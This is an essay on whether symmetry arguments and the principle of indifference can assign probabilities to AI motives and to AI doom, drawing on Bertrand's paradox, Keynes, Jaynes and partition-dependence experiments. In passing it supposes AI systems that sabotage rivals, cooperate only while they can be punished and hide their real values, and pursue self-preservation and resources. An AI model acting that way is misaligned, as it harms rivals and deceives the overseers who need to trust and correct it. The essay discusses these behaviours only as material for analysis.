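# Can symmetry arguments assign probabilities to the motivations of future AI systems?

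## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Forecasts about advanced AI often depend on how a very powerful system would treat humans and other AI systems, including AI systems that could soon exist. It might prevent humans or other AIs from gaining power comparable to its own (*lockout*). It might stay separate from them and leave them free to gain that much power (*openness*). Or it might combine with humans or other AIs into one agent, or into one system that they govern jointly (*merger*).

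Nobody knows which of these a future AI would aim at. *AI 202X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from the forecast *AI 2027*, according to which there is a lot of uncertainty about the goals of early AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems roughly as capable as people at most tasks) and no consensus in the literature. One could argue that since nobody can tell which of the three motives the AI will have, each has a probability of one third. This is a symmetry argument, an argument that several possibilities are equally probable because they are alike in some respect.

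Giving each motive a probability of one third is a substantive forecast. It implies odds of two to one that a very powerful AI will not want to shut everyone else out. Anyone who thought such lockout nearly certain, or a fantasy, should change their mind considerably on accepting this forecast, though they have learned nothing about AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander names a cruder version of this reasoning, in which people start from the premise that the situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of doing this with AI. Giving each motive one third is more careful, because it still assigns lockout a substantial probability. But it also derives a forecast from ignorance, and whether that is legitimate depends on the kind of ignorance.

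### Wanting an outcome and getting it

The words lockout, openness and merger can describe what an AI wants or what actually happens, and the two come apart easily.

Suppose an AI runs a large share of the world's data centres and decides that no rival should ever match it. It buys up the supply of advanced chips and sabotages other laboratories' training runs. If the plan works, both the motive and the outcome are lockout. Now suppose that a competitor had secretly finished its own system a month earlier and keeps copies where the first AI cannot reach them. The first AI still wants lockout, but the outcome is openness, because others are free to gain comparable power whatever it would have preferred. (Timing matters a lot in such stories. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the thought that one system will probably dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the delay before a second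 one appears.)

The same motive can also lie behind an openness story. Suppose an AI manages a country's shipping, keeps to its contracts and never interferes with anyone else's research. It may value the independence of others, or it may be ready to take over if the government loses the ability to switch it off. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) contains a model of the second possibility, in which a superintelligence can either buy zinc from humans or steal it. The superintelligence cooperates while a government can impose credible sanctions. When it is too strong for any government to punish, it always steals in a one-off encounter, because stealing saves the price of the zinc. If there are equally strong superintelligences nearby, stealing is no longer its automatic choice, and in each period it can trade, steal or skim. Its conduct changes because its surroundings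 change, so an observer who saw it only under credible sanctions could easily conclude, wrongly, that it valued the independence of others.

A merger could happen even if nobody wanted one. Suppose two rival companies have each built a powerful AI, and neither AI can defeat the other without unbearable losses. The AIs design a single successor that pursues a weighted mixture of both their goals, and hand everything over to it, though each would have preferred to win outright. Mergers between AIs and humans may be less likely to happen without deliberate effort. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander considers whether humans and AIs will merge and answers "not by default", more confidently than he gives his other answers there.

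Merger also overlaps with lockout unless we define them so that they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to the overlap in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Once several superintelligences have agreed to divide the available resources among themselves, they have no wish to divide them again with newcomers, so their merger also locks everyone else out. The simplest fix is to count every case in which the AI combines with someone as merger, however the combined system then treats outsiders, and to reserve lockout for an AI that excludes others without combining with anyone. This is a stipulation, and someone else could just as legitimately draw the line elsewhere, which would give them different cases to divide the probability among.

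The trio is an illustration, and the nearest established labels classify outcomes by who ends up with power rather than by what anyone wanted. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a singleton scenario, in which one agent improves itself until it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In its multipolar scenario, some outside factor such as an international treaty stops agents from reaching that point, although a singleton may still emerge later. A merger that took in every powerful system would count as a singleton, as would a successful lockout.

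### Dice, urns and equal shares

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most people who are about to throw a die have a credence of 1/6 that it will land on four. If a friend peeks at the result and truthfully reports an even number, that credence should rise to 1/3. The *prior* is the credence held before the evidence came in, which here is 1/6.

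The six faces form a *partition*, a set of cases that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. "Even" and "odd" form another partition of the same throws. "Even" and "greater than three" are not a partition, because a six is both and a one is neither.

The *principle of indifference* is the rule that possibilities get equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, although he did not favour it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The idea is much older, and its best-known statement comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (early nineteenth century, English translation 1902), Laplace writes that the theory of chance reduces events to a number of equally possible cases, "such as we may be equally undecided about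 in regard to their existence". The probability of an event is then the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases.

One of Laplace's examples has the same structure as the argument about AI motives. There are three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two only white, but we don't know which is which. We have no reason to think any urn is more likely than the others to hold the black balls, so the probability that a ball drawn from C is black is one third. If we then learn that A holds white balls, the black balls must be in B or C, and the probability becomes one half.

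Another of his examples shows how counting cases can give the wrong probability. The question is how probable it is that a fair coin thrown twice comes up heads at least once. The mathematician d'Alembert reasoned that if the first throw is heads, the second doesn't matter, which leaves three cases: heads on the first throw, tails then heads, or tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so he got 2/3. But the cases aren't equally probable. Heads on the first throw has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each, so the right answer is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

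D'Alembert's partition has nothing wrong with it as a partition. Its cases exclude one another and leave nothing out, but they are not equally possible. Laplace's rule for such situations is to work out the possibility of each case first, and he calls this one of the most delicate points in the whole theory. Lockout, openness and merger may be like the three urns or like d'Alembert's three cases, and the fact that there are three names for them is no help in deciding. (Matters can get worse than this: two partitions that look equally natural may yield contradictory probabilities, which is how the paradoxes of indifference arise.)

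### Three things called symmetry

A fair coin has a *physical symmetry*. Its faces are alike in every respect that affects how it lands, so neither comes up more often in the long run. The coin has this symmetry whether or not anyone knows it, and repeated throws can test for it.

*Evidential symmetry* exists between two possibilities when a person's evidence supports them equally. It can exist without physical symmetry, as an example from Laplace shows. Suppose a coin has a flaw that adds 1/20 to the chance of one face, and nobody knows which face. The coin is not fair, but any reason to expect heads on the first throw is matched by an equal reason to expect tails, so the probability of heads is still 1/2.

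This coin differs from a fair one when we consider two throws. If the flaw favours heads, the chance of two heads in a row is 11/20 × 11/20, or 121/400. If it favours tails, the chance is 9/20 × 9/20, or 81/400. The two cases are equally credible, so the probability of two heads is their average, 101/400. For a fair coin it would be 100/400. The probability is higher for the flawed coin because a head on the first throw is slight evidence that the flaw favours heads, which raises the credence in a second head from 1/2 to 101/200.

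With AI systems the gap could be much larger. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1/3 that any single AI wants lockout, and there are two AIs. If their motives were as independent as two throws of a die, the probability that both want lockout would be 1/9. But if the same training methods gave both systems the same motive, whichever it was, the probability would be 1/3. Evidential symmetry between the motives could justify the 1/3 for each AI alone without determining the probability that both want lockout.

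*Plain ignorance* means having no evidence at all, which is different from having evidence that is symmetrically balanced. A juror who slept through the trial and one who listened to everything and found the two sides exactly matched may both be unable to say who should win, but only the second has compared anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws much the same distinction, and it expresses doubt that anyone ever has no evidence at all outside artificial examples. Even with an ordinary coin, people have their own experience of tossing, the testimony of others and some relevant physics.

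The obvious way to define balanced evidence is that every outcome has the same probability given that evidence. Under this definition, inferring equal probabilities from balanced evidence is circular. To avoid the circularity, one needs a way to tell that evidence is balanced without already relying on the probabilities.

Unlike the sleeping juror, a forecaster who says "we cannot tell" about AI motives usually has plenty of evidence, such as how companies train these systems, what behaviour the training rewards, and theoretical arguments about power. This evidence is hard to weigh, but that does not mean it supports every possibility equally.

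### Bostrom's two theses

Two of those theoretical arguments come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A highly intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

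The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and possible combinations need not be equally likely, just as a loaded die can land on any of its six faces. The thesis could still encourage people to assign equal probabilities, because if intelligence goes with any goal, learning that an AI is extremely intelligent gives no reason to expect conquest rather than tolerance, or tolerance rather than union. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. He thinks an AI that cares only about pi is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare, which would make the two goals unequally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals, but explicitly does not argue that the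 final goals of actual future AIs will be random or nearly random. It leaves open that these AIs will predictably have values that put them off seeking power.

Bostrom's second thesis concerns means. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

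- staying in existence
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

Even a modest goal can lead to the last of these. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it has made 32, if it has no better use for its effort.

Other agents use resources and may be threats. So if the thesis holds fully, many different final goals lead to lockout. Yudkowsky and Soares draw that conclusion, comparing the AI to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need fuel. They argue that a superintelligence would prefer to share the future with as few others like it as possible, ideally none.

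An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the one third. Take twelve possible final goals and give each a credence of 1/12. Suppose that keeping rivals down is the best means to nine of them. Then the credence that the AI will aim at lockout is 9/12, which leaves 3/12 for openness and merger combined. Equal credences over final goals give unequal credences over ways of treating others. So the two theses are compatible, but they rule out being indifferent over both final goals and the three scenarios, unless the goals happen to split evenly. This is easy to miss in the original inference because "motive" can mean either a final goal or a way of treating others.

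It is disputed how many of the twelve goals lead to lockout, and formal tests that draw goals at random or swap rewards between outcomes address only part of the dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) includes the objection that agents have several goals at once and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. A person who could use some money may still not take it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gaining power is also different from excluding others. Power in the sense used in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is not inherently rivalrous, so one agent can gain it without another losing any. Bostrom concedes that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. An agent among equals might even adopt keeping promises as a final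 goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals.

His AI that calculates pi is also hard to place in the three-way division, because it has no final preference about rivals. It cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turns on them as soon as it expects destroying them to yield more. With the same goal, it would aim at openness in one situation and at lockout in another, so assigning a probability to its motive requires a view about the situation it will be in.

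## Giving each scenario one third

Written out in full, the argument for giving each motive a probability of one third looks like this:

1. A very powerful AI will aim at exactly one of lockout, openness and merger.
2. The available evidence does not favour any of the three over the others.
3. When the evidence favours none of the cases in a partition, each case should get the same credence.
4. Credences in the cases of a partition add up to 1.
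5. Therefore lockout, openness and merger should each get a credence of 1/3.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is the principle of indifference, and premise 4 is ordinary probability theory. Premises 1 and 2 are easier to attack. Bostrom's AI that cares only about the decimals of pi has no settled aim towards rivals, so it may need a fourth case, "none of these", and then each case gets 1/4. Anyone who finds instrumental convergence persuasive will say that the evidence favours lockout. Even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, the argument still has a problem, because premise 3 applies to every partition, and the three motives are only one of them.

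Someone who mainly wants to know whether the AI will shut others out could divide the possibilities into lockout and everything else. Someone who wants to know who gets shut out could split lockout into three: the AI excludes only humans, only other AIs, or both. Merger splits in the same way, according to whom the AI combines with. Equal credences then give lockout these probabilities:

| Cases | Number of cases | Credence in lockout |
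|---|---|---|
| Lockout; anything else | 2 | 1/2 |
| Lockout; openness; merger | 3 | 1/3 |
| Lockout of humans, of AIs, of both; openness; merger | 5 | 3/5 |
| Lockout; openness; merger with humans, with AIs, with both | 5 | 1/5 |
| Lockout split in three; openness; merger split in three | 7 | 3/7 |

If lockout makes up *k* of the cases and the alternatives make up *m*, lockout gets a probability of *k*/(*k* + *m*). A forecaster can make this any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing *k* and *m*.

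The finer divisions are meaningful because an AI could exclude other AIs without excluding humans, or the reverse. It might stop anyone from building a rival AI but leave human governments free to become as powerful as it is. Or it might trade willingly with other AIs but keep humans out of every position of power. Most people would care about this difference at least as much as about the difference between openness and merger.

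If the three motives are equally well supported, then lockout and "anything else" are not, because "anything else" contains two of the motives. Premise 2 is then false of that pair, so a defender can object that the two-case division is unfair. But the same objection applies equally to the original three cases. Lockout contains three of the possibilities in the five-case division, and if those five are equally well supported, then lockout, openness and merger are not. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that the evidence balances across these three cases in particular, and premise 3 doesn't provide one.

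Even with the three cases fixed, their probabilities depend on the order in which we separate them. Suppose a forecaster first asks whether the AI wants to combine with anyone, and gives yes and no a probability of 1/2 each. If the answer is no, the AI must want either lockout or openness, and splitting that 1/2 equally gives lockout 1/4. If the forecaster instead starts by asking whether the AI wants lockout, and again gives yes and no equal probability, lockout gets 1/2.

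Nobody can consistently hold all these credences, and a person who acted on two of them would be certain to lose money. With a credence of 1/2 in lockout, he should be willing to pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the AI aims at lockout. With a credence of 1/3, he should be willing to sell the same ticket for 34 cents. If he does both, he loses 15 cents whether or not the AI aims at lockout.

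### Bertrand's chord

This problem is much older than AI. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published its most famous example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to answer is to turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side of the triangle only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner. If that end is equally likely to land on arcs of equal length, the answer is 1/3.

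We could also consider the chord's distance from the centre. If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre. Chords closer to the centre are longer, so the chord is longer than a side if its distance is below 1/2. The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and if equal stretches of distance are equally probable, the probability is 1/2.

Or we could look at where the chord's midpoint falls. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2 with the same centre. The smaller circle has area π/4 and the large one has area π. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

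The last two calculations use the same test, since a chord's distance from the centre is its midpoint's distance. They disagree because equal steps in distance don't cover equal areas. The outer ring, from 1/2 to 1, has three times the area of the inner circle, so nobody can spread credence evenly over both distance and area.

Each answer is right for some physical way of drawing chords. Two turns of a spinner could pick the two ends, which gives 1/3. Someone could throw straws from far away onto a small circle, which gives 1/2, or throw a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle and let it mark the midpoint, which gives 1/4. Once we know the method, the problem has a definite answer and experiments can check it. Bertrand's question doesn't specify a method, and ignorance of the method doesn't tell us which quantity to treat evenly. (The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that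 the symmetries of the problem single out 1/2 anyway, one of several proposed repairs of the principle.)

### Wine and water

Having only three motives, rather than infinitely many chords, may not be enough to defend the one third, because motives also come in degrees. An AI might want slightly more power than its rivals, ten times as much, or nearly all of it, and the boundary between openness and lockout is a point on a scale.

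A glass holds a mixture of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. How probable is it that the ratio is at most 2?

The ratio of wine to water ranges from 1/3 to 3, an interval of length 3 − 1/3 = 8/3. The part of it up to 2 has length 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. If we spread our credence evenly over the ratio, the probability that it is at most 2 is 5/3 divided by 8/3, which is 5/8.

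But we could equally have described the mixture by the ratio of water to wine. That ratio also lies between 1/3 and 3, a range of the same length, 8/3. "At most twice as much wine as water" now means that the ratio is at least 1/2, and this part of the range has length 3 − 1/2 = 5/2. The probability is 5/2 divided by 8/3, which is 15/16.

Both ratios express the same claim about the same glass, and neither is more natural than the other. Using the percentage of wine instead, which lies between 25% and 75%, gives a third answer. The claim is then that wine makes up at most two thirds of the mixture, which has probability (2/3 − 1/4) / (1/2) = 5/6.

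The same numbers apply to AI. Suppose we knew that an AI wanted between a quarter and three quarters of the world's computing power. Suppose also that we classed its motive as openness if it wanted at most twice as much as it would leave for everyone else, and as lockout if it wanted more. Lockout has a probability of 3/8 if we spread credence evenly over the ratio of the AI's share to everyone else's, 1/16 if we use the inverse ratio, and 1/6 if we use the AI's percentage of the total. The highest probability is six times the lowest, although all three use the same information about the AI.

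### How many people survive

A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk applied the same reasoning to human extinction, in reply to someone who thought the outcome too unpredictable to forecast. The argument was that we can't predict what will happen when transformative AI arrives, so we have no reason to favour any particular number of survivors. We should therefore give equal credence to every number from zero up to *N*, the population of an intergalactic civilisation. Extinction corresponds to only one of these numbers, so its probability is almost zero. The commenter thought this was a bad argument, and offered it because it seemed to have the same structure as the other person's.

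Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is 10²⁰. The probability of extinction is then about one in a hundred billion billion. Dividing the possibilities into "extinct" and "not extinct" would instead make it one half. The even spread also implies that the chance of ending up with fewer people than are alive today is below one in ten billion. So a person who claimed to know nothing would be practically certain that AI will enormously increase the population.

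In another version from the commenter, each person independently has a 50% chance of survival, so roughly half of humanity lives. With eight billion people, it would be practically certain that the number of survivors falls within 300,000 of four billion. That forecast is absurdly precise for one based on ignorance. It comes from treating every possible list of survivors as equally probable, when very few of those lists are nearly empty or nearly full. A 50% chance for each person doesn't require that assumption. If an AI would kill either everyone or no one, each person could still have a 50% chance of survival, and the probability of extinction would also be 50%.

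### Four ways to survive

Serious estimates of AI risk also divide up the future, and the division can affect the result. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four main ways for humanity to survive:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity outlaws the research that would lead to such systems.
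- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy humanity.

If all four fail, the result is what they call doom, which covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years. It doesn't cover a future in which AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so some kinds of lockout would count as survival. They give merger no story of its own and suggest treating a synthesis of humans and AIs as a special case of alignment.

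To get the probability of doom, they multiply four numbers: the chance that technical plateau fails, the chance that cultural plateau fails if technical plateau has failed, and so on. They compare this to tossing four possibly biased coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. A "moderate optimist", who gives each story a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, arrives at a probability of doom of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% arrives at 0.9⁴, about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% arrives at 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

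Cappelen and colleagues also consider people with favourites. An "alignment fan" gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, and arrives at 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan" gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and arrives at 47.88%. Someone who is only willing to say that each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance is left with a range for doom from about 32% to 81%. (They print 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

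They don't derive the 50% from indifference, and they argue at length that each story faces serious difficulties. They conclude that doom has a significant probability, say at least 5%. One of their arguments is that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs alignment or oversight to work in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the probability of doom below 5%.

Someone who did rely on indifference would get very different results from small changes to the list. If we count the two plateaus as one story and give each of the three remaining stories a 50% chance, the probability of doom rises to 12.5%. If we ask only whether AI will become extremely powerful, and whether it will destroy humanity if it does, the probability is 25%. If we treat the four stories and doom as five equally probable outcomes, it is 20%.

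Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, openly applies the principle to the four stories, while noting that it is controversial. He first gives each story a 50% chance, which makes the probability of doom 6.25%. He then splits oversight's 50% evenly between methods that use AI to watch other AI, which work only if the watching AI is aligned, and methods that don't need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, only the second group is left, so oversight has a 25% chance and the probability of doom becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. This is a 50% increase, though he calls it roughly 33%. Adding methods that depend on a ban on powerful AI, which are also unavailable by that point, raises the probability of doom to about 10.4%.

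Indifference does not clearly require these adjustments. One could suppose that alignment has failed, ask whether the remaining methods of oversight will work, and give yes and no half each. The probability of doom would then return to 6.25%. Grossi's next example lowers the probability of doom instead, by adding a fifth story for whatever else might save humanity. If that story gets 50%, doom falls to 3.125%. If it turns out to be four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, doom falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all story a probability, or even a range.

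The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related objection in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), which is that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. This objection applies even to people who never use indifference. For example, there could be many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, which fail to destroy humanity only because each would stop the others from taking over. This scenario isn't a plateau or alignment, and it is at best an odd kind of oversight. If the list leaves out stories like this, multiplying the probabilities that each story fails gives only an upper bound on the probability of doom. Adding a story called "everything else" makes the list logically complete, but Dung thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of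 what is in it. He recommends combining the upper bound with a lower bound from arguments that describe particular ways AI could destroy humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were happy to add such a world of many AIs as a fifth story. They consider their four stories a useful way to divide up the future, but not the only correct one. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a better party. Your list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

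The analogy works if we understand AI about as well as we understand parties. People have missed many parties, so we know the usual reasons. Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so it's much harder to tell whether a list of ways to survive it is nearly complete.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, instead objects to the case against the alignment story. He points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, and that this alone is no strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He therefore sees no good reason yet to rule out a high probability for alignment. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, and that humans may be unable to deter a superintelligence. The disagreement matters considerably to the estimate, since with 90% for alignment and 50% for each of the other three stories,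 the probability of doom would be 1.25%. But it is at least about how AIs would behave, so relabelling the cases could not settle it.

In the same replies, they use another three-way division, which they call naive: humans and AIs coexist peacefully, humans control AIs, or AIs control humans. They don't give these equal probabilities. Someone who did would give AI control one third, by the same reasoning that gave lockout one third, even though the two lists differ and this one omits merger.

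### How the list affects people's answers

People who have never heard of the principle of indifference often reason in a similar way. As a result, their probability judgements shift with the way a question divides up the possibilities, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. Decision analysts run into it when they ask experts for probabilities, because they often begin by giving the expert a list of possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the answers are systematically biased towards equal probabilities for the items on whatever list the analyst used. Their explanation is that people start by giving every event on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

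Two years earlier, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had produced the effect without a list, by rewording questions. They asked some participants how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two cases, yes and no. They asked others about the same event in different words, namely how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases. Across three pairs of questions like this, with 94 participants, 49% of the answers to the many-case wording matched an equal share among the many cases, such as one seventh, compared with only 19% of the answers to the yes-or-no wording.

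Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans whom they recruited online. They randomly assigned each participant to one wording or the other. The median answers were:

| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Many-case wording | Equal share of the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
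| Michigan wins a lacrosse title against six other teams | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for which 100 people applied | 70% | 50% | 10% |

In the weekday question, the longer list makes the event look more probable, and people's answers went up. So the many-case wording doesn't simply make people give lower numbers.

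In the job question, participants had evidence from part of a recommendation letter, which described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The median answer was far above an equal share under either wording, so people were clearly using the letter or something else they believed. The wording still made a difference of 20 percentage points.

The effects were weaker than in 2003, roughly half as large for the two weather questions, and the difference for the IBM question could be due to chance. An experiment with choices instead of estimates failed to replicate. In the original, participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on getting $50 if a particular company's shares rose the most. 23% gambled under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while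 FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. Partition dependence in stated probabilities looks real, but its size varies a lot between questions, and it's less clear that it changes what people do.

People can apply a good rule carelessly, so none of this refutes the principle of indifference. But it makes agreement on one third weaker evidence that one third is correct. If a survey asked experts to divide 100% among lockout, openness and merger, their answers would probably shift towards a third each, even if they had good evidence for a different split.

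Researchers have modelled this drift in a way that suggests how to correct for it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a weighted average of the person's real support for the event and the share it would get if probability were split evenly across the list. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar average and adds terms for the influence of earlier answers.

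Suppose an expert's evidence supports a credence of 10% in lockout, but her answers give equal weight to that figure and to the share lockout would get if every case on the list were equally likely. When the list is lockout, openness and merger, she says about 22%, halfway between 10% and a third. When it is lockout and "anything else", she says 30%. When it is the five cases with lockout split in three, she gives those three a total of 35%. An analyst who used only one list couldn't tell how much it had affected her answer, but an analyst who used two could work it out, assuming the list had the same weight both times. Moving from three cases to two raised the equal share by about 17 percentage points and her answer by about 8, so the list has a weight of one half. Correcting either answer for this gives 10%.

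## When equal evidence justifies equal probability

Suppose a stranger tells you that he has a playing card in his pocket. A pack has 52 cards, so the probability that his is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But you could also divide the possibilities into a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3, and then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs, which gives the four of clubs a probability of 1/6. Huemer (2009) uses this example in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* to show that some partitions are clearly better than others. Almost everyone prefers 1/52, even without a general rule for choosing partitions.

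People also rely on the principle of indifference when they accept a doctor's estimate of how likely they are to be ill, given a test result. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that medical statistics usually start from a flat prior, which spreads credence evenly over the possible values. Anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for accepting the doctor's estimate. Greaves concludes that the paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle and that some restricted version must be true, although nobody yet knows how to state it for most of the cases that matter.

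### Cases that cannot be divided

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes proposed applying the principle of indifference only to indivisible alternatives. Two alternatives don't qualify for equal probabilities if we know that one of them splits into alternatives of the same form as the other. In one of his examples, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle gives each a probability of 1/3. But if we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. Keynes's restriction rules out this second division, because the British Isles split into two places of the same kind as France.

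This also rules out giving lockout and "anything else" half each, but it doesn't justify giving one third to each of the original three cases, because lockout can be divided too, according to whom the AI excludes. The resulting cases can be divided again, for example by whether the AI uses force, law or persuasion.

The outcomes of a die roll divide naturally into six faces, and there the division can stop. A die that lands on four may be turned north or south, but its direction does not add another face. Motives have no obvious stopping point, and quantities such as the share of computing power that an AI wants have none at all, because any range divides into smaller ranges. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, thinks it far-fetched that one description could have a property that entitles us to apply the principle of indifference only to it. He adds that even if such a property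 existed, the paradoxes would return for anyone who did not know about it.

Even when a finest partition exists, spreading credence evenly over it can make learning impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that we have seen 100 ravens out of 1,000, all of them black. If ravens can only be black or white, and every list of colours for the other 900 is equally probable, the probability that all 1,000 are black is 1/2⁹⁰⁰. We have learned nothing about the rest from the first 100. According to Huemer, Keynes endorsed a distribution of this kind. Applied to AI, it would give equal probability to every possible list of motives for the next hundred systems. If the first 99 all turned out to want openness, we would be no more confident about the hundredth than we were at the start.

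### Treating equivalent problems alike

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) accepts that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible, so he applies the principle of indifference to problems instead. Someone who knows exactly the same things about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both.

Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size or position of the circle. Jaynes reasons that if the question has an answer, that answer must stay the same when we change either slightly. He pictures the chord as a long straw tossed onto the circle, and then draws a smaller circle with the same centre. Someone who knows only that a straw has crossed a circle knows the same about both circles, so the straws should be distributed the same way relative to each.

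This rules out the answer 1/3, because if the ends of the chords are spread evenly around the large circle, they are not spread evenly around the small one. The remaining distributions give the chord a probability of (1/2)^*q* of being longer than the triangle's side, where *q* can be any positive number. Bertrand's other two answers, 1/2 and 1/4, correspond to *q* = 1 and *q* = 2.

To choose between them, Jaynes moves the circle a little to one side. If the chords' midpoints are spread evenly over the original circle, as the answer 1/4 requires, the same straws form chords whose midpoints are not spread evenly over the shifted circle. Only *q* = 1 gives the same distribution in both circles, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor until 128 had landed across it, and the chord lengths closely fitted his prediction.

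According to Jaynes, the experiment worked because nobody can toss straws precisely enough to make the results differ between two circles an inch apart. He also cited a much grander success, James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century derivation of the viscosity of gases, which treated certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible. Maxwell's prediction of how viscosity depends on density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

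Critics reply that the symmetries don't determine the answer without an assumption about how the straws fall. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) describes an alternative from one critic, Drory, in which we impale the straws on darts and throw the darts. This procedure also treats circles of every size and position alike, but if the darts land evenly over the circle's area and the straws point in random directions, the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is about 0.61.

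More generally, ignorance can produce too many symmetries. Suppose all we know is that an AI wants some share *x* of the world's computing power, between none and all of it. We could just as well describe its motive by the share it would leave to others, 1 − *x*. If our credences must look the same under both descriptions, there is a 50% probability that *x* is below 1/2. Norton shows that many other redescriptions have the same kind of symmetry, in that applying them twice returns the original number. One of them replaces *x* with 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²). If our credences must look the same under that description as well, there is also a 50% probability that *x* is below about 0.29. Together, the two requirements give zero probability to shares between about 29% and 50%, and Norton proves that repeating the argument gives zero probability to the rest of the range too. Complete ignorance about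 *x* provides no reason to dismiss the square-root formula as artificial.

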